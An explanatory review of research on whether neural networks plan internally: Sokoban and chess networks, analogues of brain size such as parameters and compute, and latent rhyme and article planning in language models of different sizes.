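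The network extends its routes with small sets of weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels. If the "right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel makes it active at the next square to the right, where the box would end up. A backward kernel extends the route from the target towards the box. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, so that a route can turn a corner. These are weaker, so the network tends to extend a route in a straight line for as long as it can.

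These kernels encode where a box will be after a push, so they amount to part of a world model. The network seems to have learned this part from reward alone, since nobody built a world model into it.

The network also needs to abandon routes that don't work. Walls produce negative activation in the path channels, and the same kernels that extend a route carry this negative activation back along it. The route fades from the blocked end back to a point where another route was possible, and that route can then grow. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activation at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from abandoning routes in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term channels, where negative activation also has other uses.

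When more than one route remains, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a small advantage for one direction quickly grows until the others are inactive.

A small board with one box shows how these parts work together. The target is below and to the right of the box, and the box can reach it equally well by going down and then right or right and then down.

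1. By the second tick of the first step, both routes are already faintly visible. The layers that read the board have activated the "down" and "right" channels around the box and the target, and at the box's own square the two are about equally strong.
2. Over the next few ticks, the kernels extend both routes forwards from the box and backwards from the target, and carry them round the corners. Negative activation stops them from running into walls or past the target.
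3. Meanwhile, "down" and "right" suppress each other at the box's square. By the last tick of the second step, "down" has won, because its channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly.
4. The kernels spread this result along the rest of the path, strengthening the winning route while the other dies away.

When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

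The network normally picks the shorter of two routes, but it doesn't seem to measure their lengths. A short route usually wins because it takes fewer ticks to complete. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network picked the longer one. It therefore evaluates routes fairly crudely, by rejecting blocked ones and otherwise picking whichever connects strongly first. Taufeeque and colleagues still call the network a mesa-optimizer, which is a stronger claim than saying it plans.

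The way routes grow probably also explains much of the benefit from extra time. Each run of a layer can extend a route by only one square, so a long route takes many runs. On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded before they were complete. Strengthening the weights that maintain and extend routes let the network solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

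Four other networks, trained separately with different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. The explanation covers how the network finds a route for a box much better than how it decides which box to move first, and Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain when it switches between boxes. Pushing boxes in the wrong order is one of the main ways to make a Sokoban level unsolvable, so if the network can foresee which order will work, an important part of its foresight remains unexplained.

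### Look-ahead in a chess network

A second example is a larger and quite different network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines the network with a separate search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and chooses a move in a single forward pass. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes pieces of text. Components called attention heads move information between squares.

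This network learned by imitating the results of look-ahead searches that an earlier version of Leela had run. Its training therefore encouraged look-ahead more directly than the Sokoban networks' training did.

Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, where Black has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

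To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered version of each board and copied the activations at one square into the run on the original board. At the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example), copying the layer 10 activations had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move would land, the most important other square had a much smaller effect.

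They also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect at least as large as lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

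This is good evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them, but not that it compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and said they had not tested for search. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often Leela relies on it in ordinary games.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether Leela considers alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles with a second promising line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy was low at that distance. The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. The attention head that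 Jenner and colleagues had found was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and mattered much less in other puzzles. Leela may therefore have several specialised ways of looking ahead instead of one general procedure.

A newer Leela network also seems to handle candidate moves side by side. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into simpler features and traced which ones affected each move. Different moves depended on largely separate pathways. In one position, the network gave a higher probability to a pawn capture (35.8%) than to a queen move that was checkmate (28.8%). Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defence. The pathways are separate partly because the network is designed to score each move from the activations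 at the squares where the move starts and ends. Separate pathways are compatible with search, but a network could also score each move separately using heuristics.

Leela may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the part of the network that chooses a move to the activations at each layer, to see what Leela would have played if it had stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer and the final layer did not. When they repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, the signs of look-ahead were somewhat weaker but still present.

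Most of the correct moves in these puzzles began a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't fully isolate it, because in a general set of puzzles the same adjustment also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. The adjustment therefore seems to make the network better at tactical puzzles overall, as well as helping it play answers it had already found.

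These puzzles show why it is hard to judge planning from behaviour alone. Someone who saw only Leela's final moves might conclude that it had not looked far enough ahead. Bush and colleagues' definition also requires a plan to influence what the agent does, and here the look-ahead raised the probability of the right move without determining the choice. Whether a network can plan is therefore a separate question from whether a plan decides its next action.

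### How much depends on the grid?

Sokoban suits the DRC unusually well. The network has a place for every square, and its weights pass information between neighbouring squares, just as boxes move from one square to the next. It can therefore represent a route on the board as a line of activation with the same shape. In Guez and colleagues' tests, the recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of ordinary levels and gained nothing from extra time. Recurrence alone does not seem to have been enough for it to learn the same method.

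Leela shows that look-ahead can also develop in a transformer, whose attention heads can connect distant squares directly. But Leela too has a separate position for each square, and chess is also played on a grid. Guez and colleagues got good results in several other games, including some Atari games, but high scores don't show how a network chooses its moves.

Bush and colleagues got less clear results in another grid game, a small version of Pac-Man in which the player collects food while ghosts chase it. They saw little sign of the movement information that their probes had found in Sokoban. Probes did better when they predicted only the next 16 steps, and the network seemed to plan paths towards nearby goals and change them often. Bush and colleagues suspect that these probes captured something that only correlates with the real plan. There may be less reason to plan to the end in this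 game, because the ghosts respond to the player's movements and new food and ghosts appear each time the player clears the maze.

All of these networks plan narrowly, if they plan at all. A DRC that can find a route on an unfamiliar Sokoban board can't use the same skill to play chess. In this way it is more like *Portia* choosing a walkway than a person planning a journey. The DRC has just over a million parameters, so it is good evidence that a small network can plan narrowly, but it is weak evidence about how much capacity broad planning would take.

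The grid also makes plans easier for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues could guess that information about a square would be in that square's activations, and Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves at the squares where pieces would land. Without such a layout, Bush and colleagues note, researchers would have to probe all the activations in a layer, perhaps with more complicated probes. A more complicated probe is also more likely to work out the answer itself, so its success would be weaker evidence that the network had a plan.

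## What in a neural network corresponds to brain size?

The chess network Leela has about 85 times as many parameters as the DRC that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained on Sokoban, and a chimpanzee's brain is about 50 times as large as a New Caledonian crow's. Whether these ratios are comparable depends on what in a network, if anything, corresponds to brain tissue. Parameters could correspond to synapses, or units to neurons. The genome may also correspond to whatever specifies a network before it learns, and the brain's energy use to the computation behind each decision.

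### Synapses and parameters

A neural network's weights are similar to a brain's synapses in that both control how strongly one unit or cell affects the next, and both change with learning. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this similarity to forecast when AI would transform the economy (TAI stands for transformative AI). Cotra uses figures of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for a human brain and about 7,500 for the nematode worm *C. elegans*. By these figures, the DRC's 1.29 million parameters are about 170 times the worm's synapse count, and a human brain has at least 75 million times as many synapses as the DRC has parameters.

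However, a network can use the same weight in many places, while a brain can't do that with a synapse. The DRC applies the weights in its repeated layers at every square of the board on each of its three ticks, so on a 10-by-10 board it uses each of them about 300 times per move. A brain doing the same computation in the same way would need separate synapses for each square, or about 100 times as many as those layers have weights. Transformers also reuse their weights for every piece of text they process. Counting one synapse as one parameter therefore makes these networks look smaller than they should.

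### Neurons and units

A neuron in the cortex does more than a unit in an artificial neural network, because its branches, called dendrites, process inputs before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how much this adds by training networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network of five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

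According to *In the Spotlight*, an article from the brain research centre ELSC, imitating the model neuron took roughly 600 to 900 simple units. Multiplying this by the 16.3 billion neurons in a human cortex gives 10 to 15 trillion units, but that is probably not a good estimate of how large a network would need to be to match the cortex. The network had to reproduce everything the model neuron did, and the brain may use only part of it. Some of the layers may also have been needed only because a standard network is poorly suited to imitating a neuron.

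Neurons also differ between species. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that neural networks of every depth tested were less accurate at imitating a model of a human neuron than a model of a rat neuron. Two animals with the same neuron count could therefore have quite different computing capacity.

Artificial networks with the same number of parameters can have different numbers of neurons. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares a layer of eight simple neurons with eight inputs each to a layer of four neurons with four dendrites each and four inputs per dendrite. Both layers have 64 weights, but the first has twice as many neurons.

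### The genome and what comes before learning

An animal is born with a brain that evolution has partly organised. The closest counterpart in AI is what programmers decide before training: the architecture, the training method and how to set the initial weights, which are usually random. Training then has to produce some of what an animal inherits, as well as what it learns during its life. Cotra mentions that babies may be born with some understanding of faces and physical objects, which a network would have to learn from data.

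One of Cotra's estimates, the genome anchor, treats each byte of the human genome as a parameter. This gives about 750 million parameters, roughly 400,000 times fewer than Cotra's main estimate for a transformative network. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a small network, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in typical networks.

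Genome length would be a poor proxy for planning capacity, because what the genome specifies matters much more than its length. Mice and humans have almost the same number of base pairs.

The genome may matter more as the bottleneck that favours compact designs such as search. Hubinger and colleagues call this bottleneck an information funnel, and suggest that one might appear in AI if a system learned to design network architectures for many different problems, since a single design policy would have to work for all of them. If the bottleneck helped produce planning in animals, networks trained in the ordinary way lack one of the causes of planning, however many parameters they have.

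### Energy and compute per decision

Large brains have to provide benefits that make up for the energy they use. The nearest equivalent to this energy use in a network is computation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so a billion parameters need about two billion FLOPs.

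Cotra considered computation more fundamental than parameter count and easier to compare across designs. Energy use is a worse measure because it depends heavily on the hardware. The same network uses less energy on a more efficient chip but plans no better.

The number of FLOPs a network uses between receiving a problem and acting is probably the best of these measures for planning, because it limits how many possible futures the network can evaluate. A network may not reach that limit, since it can use a great deal of computation to recognise a pattern and then follow a fixed rule.

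### Estimating the brain's computing power

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOPs per second would be enough to do what a human brain does. The main method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each active about 0.1 to 2 times a second, so it handles between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 synaptic signals per second. Modelling each signal takes one or more operations, and Carlsmith found totals of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second plausible. Other methods scaled up from parts of the visual system that artificial networks can imitate, or used the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.

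Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOPs per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. The minimum could be lower than these estimates, since there may be more efficient ways to do what the brain does. The estimates also leave out memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

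Cotra used Carlsmith's work to forecast AI progress. She assumed that human designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones and estimated that a transformative network would run on about 10^16 FLOPs per second. She divided this by 30, a rough ratio based on existing networks, to get about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain. She was much less certain about the computation needed for training. Her estimate was 10^24 FLOPs when she started from the computation a human brain performs by age 32, and 10^41 when she started from that of all the animal brains in our evolutionary history.

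The forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but badly underestimated improvements in algorithms. Cotra expected the efficiency of training to improve by about 30% a year, and later data suggested 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes training about 4 times as efficient and the second 243 times. A given amount of computation therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability, even if the estimate for the brain is right.

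Forecasters now rely more on measuring what AI systems can do. The evaluator METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026 METR increased the number of test tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By November it was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer set of tasks. The AI Futures Project uses these time horizons to forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

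Time horizons can be measured without deciding what corresponds to a synapse. But they don't show how a model completes a task, so they can't replace brain size in an argument about planning. A model might complete a long task by planning ahead or by responding well to each situation as it arises.

### Why a parameter total can mislead

A network's total parameter count and the amount it computes can each change without the other. The table shows what happens to four measures when a developer or user changes one thing about a language model. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must run one after another before the network gives its answer.

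| Change | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Serial depth | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the layers wider | More | More | Same | More |
| Add new layers | More | More | More | More |
| Add experts but use the same number per token | More | Same | Same | About the same |
| Repeat the existing layers | Same | Same | More | More |
| Let the model write more before answering | Same | Same | More | More |
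| Take several separate answers and pick one | Same | Same | About the same | More |

Parameters also store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A larger model may therefore store many more facts without being better at comparing courses of action. This makes parameter count a less misleading proxy for planning capacity in a Sokoban network, which has few facts to learn, than in a language model.

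The "experts" in the table belong to a design called mixture of experts. Some of the network's layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token. The total is a better guide to how much the model can store, while the number used per token is a better guide to how much it computes. The total may be the better counterpart to the number of synapses in a brain, because most synapses are also inactive at any given moment.

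Neither number measures serial depth, which matters for planning because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Each run of a DRC layer extends a route by only one square, so a 20-square route takes about ten runs even if it grows from both ends at once. Making the layers wider would not reduce the number of runs.

A network can get more depth by running the same layers several times, as the DRC does. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the brain similarly, as a system whose state at each moment depends on its previous state and new input.

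A standard transformer keeps its whole history available and passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, while a looped transformer runs some or all of its layers repeatedly. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, found that on problems such as addition, a looped network nearly matched an ordinary one of the same depth with several times as many parameters. Looped language models also did well on reasoning tasks, but lagged further behind on questions that depend on memorised facts. Cutting parameters while keeping depth thus affected knowledge more than reasoning, which is some of the best evidence that parameter count mixes the two.

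A user can also increase the number of loops after training. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its results on reasoning tests kept improving with more loops, up to the amount of computation used by an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters.

In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a small recursive network, with two layers and 7 million parameters, to improve a draft answer by running the same layers over it many times. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which test whether a solver can work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. DeepSeek R1, a language model with almost 100,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the small network had trained specifically on this kind of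 puzzle and could do nothing else. On hard Sudoku puzzles, two layers run more often did better than four layers run less often (87.4% against 79.5%). These scores show that parameter count can be a very poor guide to success on a narrow reasoning task, but they don't show that the small network plans.

Language models can also gain depth by writing out their reasoning. Each new token takes another forward pass, which can build on everything written so far. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can therefore run up to 60,000 layers in sequence with no change in its parameters. This is one form of test-time compute, the computation a trained network uses to solve a problem. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* links the arrival of test-time compute around 2024 to a faster rise in time horizons, and notes that Cotra's model did not track it. Parameter count doesn't measure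 this added computation, and brain size has the same limitation because an animal can think for longer without its brain growing.

### Does more capacity favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues expect search both in networks with plenty of capacity and in those so limited that they need compressed solutions. Their example of compression is a network trained on a single long maze. Suppose the maze has 1,000 junctions, each with two exits. Listing the right exits takes 1,000 bits, and a maze twice as long takes 2,000, but a procedure for searching mazes stays the same length. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it may produce a network that can solve any maze, even after training on only one.

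This suggests that search might not steadily increase or decrease with network size. A network too small to hold either the list or the search procedure will fail. A network with room only for the procedure must search to succeed. A larger network could use either, and which one it learns would depend on whether training favours simple solutions. The sizes at which these changes happen would differ from task to task.

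Training also has to be able to find the search procedure. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half of a search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues expect greater capacity to help with this problem, which they call reachability.

They also distinguish a limit on description length from a limit on time. If a network has to answer quickly, training is more likely to produce precomputed heuristics and less likely to produce search at run time. Memory has the opposite effect because it lets a network spread a long computation over several steps.

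If a network uses each weight only once, limiting its parameters also limits its computation, so the limit could discourage search as well as encourage compression. Repeating layers separates the two effects, because the network can do a lot of computation with few parameters. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, a small looped network may be more likely to search than a much larger one with only a few wide layers. The DRC fits this prediction, but the ResNet that Bush and colleagues studied also seemed to plan without repeating its layers, so repetition doesn't seem to be necessary for planning.

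Capacity also affects safety. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a large capacity makes a mesa-optimizer more likely but also makes it easier for the network to represent the intended objective accurately. A time limit may make mesa-optimizers rarer, but any that appear may be more likely to pursue a simple substitute for the intended objective, because the substitute takes less computation.

### Could a network have a relative brain size?

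Relative brain size is meant to isolate an animal's spare brain tissue. A similar measure for networks might subtract the parameters that store knowledge:

spare parameters = total parameters − (bits of stored knowledge / bits stored per parameter)

At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters that had stored 10 billion bits of facts would use 5 billion parameters for them and have 2 billion to spare. This count of spare parameters is only a suggested measure. Two bits is roughly the most a parameter can store, so real models probably use more parameters for the same facts. A network can also use the same weights for facts and procedures, and some facts are part of planning, such as the fact that a box in a corner is stuck. The measure would be useful only if learning more facts made a network less able to plan.

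The parameters that handle input and output may be a closer match to the parts of the brain that run the body. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, has an embedding table of about 410 million parameters. That would be 41% of a model with a billion parameters but less than 1% of one with 70 billion. Subtracting these parameters is easier than estimating how much knowledge a model stores, but the total still includes the parameters that store facts.

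Any leftover capacity might also be there for historical reasons. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) used the size of evolved networks as a stand-in for brain size in simulated animals that had to find food and avoid poison as the seasons changed. Populations that had first evolved in an unchanging environment could still have larger networks than others after a long time in a changing one. Where the seasons changed predictably, this history did not significantly affect how well they fed. Size may partly reflect a lineage's history, as with the seals and early whales that Smaers and colleagues discuss.

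### Changes in how information flows

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, argue that the most important changes in animal cognition were changes in how information moves through the nervous system, and not increases in size. They propose five types:

- **Decentralized:** a net of nerves with no brain, as in hydras.
- **Centralized:** a brain that mostly passes information forward from the senses to the muscles, as in flatworms.
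- **Recurrent:** a brain in which later stages feed back to earlier ones, as in insects.
- **Laminated:** several recurrent systems that run in parallel and interact, as in vertebrates and octopuses.
- **Reflective:** a brain that can represent and change its own flow of information, as in humans.

Recurrence matters most for the comparison with networks. Barron and colleagues say it saves space but takes more time, because a brain can reuse a circuit instead of growing another layer. They suggest that recurrence first evolved to save energy and only later made new abilities possible, including simple predictions of an action's results. A laminated brain can make such predictions over several timescales at once. If they are right, a small recurrent brain could look ahead in ways that a larger one without feedback could not. This fits the evidence that animals with very few neurons can do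 narrow kinds of planning.

The history of these transitions is partly speculative, since brains don't fossilise. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, recurrence and lamination, in artificial networks. They trained networks with 32 to 512 neurons to tell whether strings of 12 letters followed a hidden grammar. After they controlled for the number of neurons and layers, networks with gated recurrence, in which each unit learns what to keep and what to forget, beat networks without feedback on every grammar, by 1.3 percentage points on the simplest and 3.7 on the most complex. Networks with plain recurrence usually did worse than those without feedback, probably because plain recurrent networks are hard to train. Lamination made little difference, and slightly hurt the recurrent networks.

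These results support the idea that information flow matters at a given size, but only one kind of recurrence helped, and only by a few percentage points. A gated unit also normally has about three times as many weights as a plain recurrent one, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra weights. The test may understate what recurrence can do, though, because every string had 12 letters. A network could often judge even the complex grammars by comparing letters a fixed distance apart, without keeping track of the whole string.

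## Do language models plan more as parameter count grows?

Developers often release a language model in several sizes that share a design and much of their training. Comparing models within such a family is a fairer test of parameter count as a proxy than comparing a chess network with a Sokoban network. But it is hard to tell whether a model plans at all, because latent planning takes place in the model's internal activity and, unlike a plan the model writes out, never appears in the text.

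### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model produces one token at a time. When it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could improvise most of the line and then look for a last word that rhymes and makes sense, or it could pick the last word first and write towards it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it produced this line, they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate parts of the model more readably. The transcoder breaks the model's activity into 30 million features, many of which stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit"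 and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to suit. When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the ending changed too, but only if they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

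This is good evidence that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan. They tested the effect of position in only one poem. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's parameter count, so the result can't show how large a model has to be to plan this way.

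### From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of models with public parameters. They define latent planning as requiring both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a later word or idea causes it to produce that word or idea. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word or idea. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. That is only forward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

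Both conditions require causal evidence. If a model is listing even numbers, for example, a probe could probably predict the next several tokens from the model's activity, even though the task takes no planning.

The main test uses the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". The test had 458 examples, 105 of which needed "an". All five models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. When the answer was "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", those with 4 and 8 billion were sometimes correct, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was correct more than 80% of the time.

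A second task gave a similar result at a somewhat smaller size. If there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, the model should continue "Now there" with "is", because only one dog remains. The 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance when the answer was "is", while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were always right. The smaller models could do the subtraction, but they wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so the number they were about to give did not affect the verb. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", even the largest model chose "la" in no more than about 60% of the examples that needed it.

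Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to examine what happened inside the models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" became active before the model produced the article, and they strengthened other features that favour "an". When they set such planning features to zero in examples that a model had got right, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in examples that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", probably because a model can get those examples right by default.

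Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have part of the mechanism. When they wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. The two smallest models rarely had any.

One simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words go together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planned word seems to act mostly through intermediate steps. Another explanation is that the model stores "an accountant" as if it were one long word, but this can't easily explain "is 1 dog". The results are reasonable evidence of planning, though only one word ahead.

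### How far ahead do these models plan?

Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

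To test backward planning, researchers took lines that a model had written with and without being pushed towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word of each. They then asked the model to supply a last word while pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the model had been building up to that rhyme in the changed lines, it should have been more likely to produce it there than in the original lines, but the rhyme was about equally likely in both. The models seem to do something close to improvisation, writing most of the line without preparing for the rhyme, then looking back at the first line when they are near the end.

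The larger models did show some planning over a few words. For example, a feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the night". But when Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in ordinary stories, only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and had earlier words that led up to it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more signs of planning with a simpler method. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they computed

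change = 1.5 × (average activity for lines rhyming with "pain" − average activity for lines rhyming with "sick")

and added it to the model's activity at one position near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in some that were poor at rhyming.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. If "And stood for years, enduring every trick" led up to its rhyme, for example, the model that wrote it should choose a word with that rhyme more often than chance when given the line without "trick". All 23 models did. Lines written under the change led up to the new rhyme about as well as normal lines led up to the old one.

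Maar and colleagues concluded that planning is already present at 1 billion parameters, though weaker than in larger models. This is hard to reconcile with the couplet results for Qwen-3, but the two methods differ. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features they could identify, and they say their search missed a fair number, so they may have changed only part of a plan. Maar and colleagues changed everything that differed on average between two groups of lines. However, their change usually worked best on the last word of the first line, in early layers, where it may only alter which word the model rhymes with. That would explain the new rhyme, but not why the words leading up to it also suit it.

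The size a model needs to choose the right article also depends on how researchers set up the task. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters predict the coming word internally and use its first sound to choose between "a" and "an". In one experiment, they gave the models a Chinese sentence containing an invented word to translate, and changed only the part of the word's internal representation that marks whether it starts with a vowel sound. This shifted the models' preference from "a" to "an". The noun was in the sentence they were translating, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's models had to work it out from a description. Fourteen billion parameters is therefore not a general minimum for this kind of planning.

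### Patching the line break

Ma and Rui (2026) asked in *Where's the Plan?* where models keep information about a coming rhyme and whether they use it there. They first trained probes on couplets from three model families. In the larger models, the probes predicted the rhyming word much better from activity at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models had a clear gap.

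A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Ma and Rui followed up with activation patching, the copying of activity between runs that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela. One of Ma and Rui's tests worked as follows:

1. They ran the model on a first line ending in "a sudden sense of fear", followed by the opening words "and hoped that", and recorded its activity at the line break in each layer.
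2. They ran it on the same text with "fright" in place of "fear". In one layer, they replaced the activity at the line break with the recording from the first run.
3. They let the model finish the line. Normally it should rhyme with "fright". If it now rhymed with "fear", the copied activity must have carried information about the rhyme that the model used.
4. They repeated this 20 times for each of five pairs of prompts, in every layer, and did the same for the last word of the first line.

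In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break redirected 63% of the outputs at the best layer, the 33rd of 62. Patching the last word worked well in early layers but lost its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads.

They also patched all layers at once. The table shows how often the output took the new rhyme, out of 100 attempts for each entry:

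| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes can read information about the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but the models don't seem to use it. They keep drawing on the last word of the first line instead. They may still plan the rhyme, because the experiment tests where a model gets its information, not whether it prepares for the ending. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break is not essential. When Maar and colleagues stopped later words from drawing on either the line break or the last word of the first line, the model could still plan well. It failed only when they blocked both.

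With only five prompt pairs, the exact success rate at Gemma's best layer is uncertain. It ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%. But the difference between the models probably isn't due to chance, because Gemma's rate is still far above the other models' rates, and Ma and Rui got the same pattern when they used a version of Maar's method with many more prompts.

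### Why size is a poor guide across families

In Gemma-3, the amount of information that probes can read at the line break grows steadily with model size, but the model's use of that information appears suddenly between 12 and 27 billion parameters. Tests of only the three smaller models would have given no reason to expect this.

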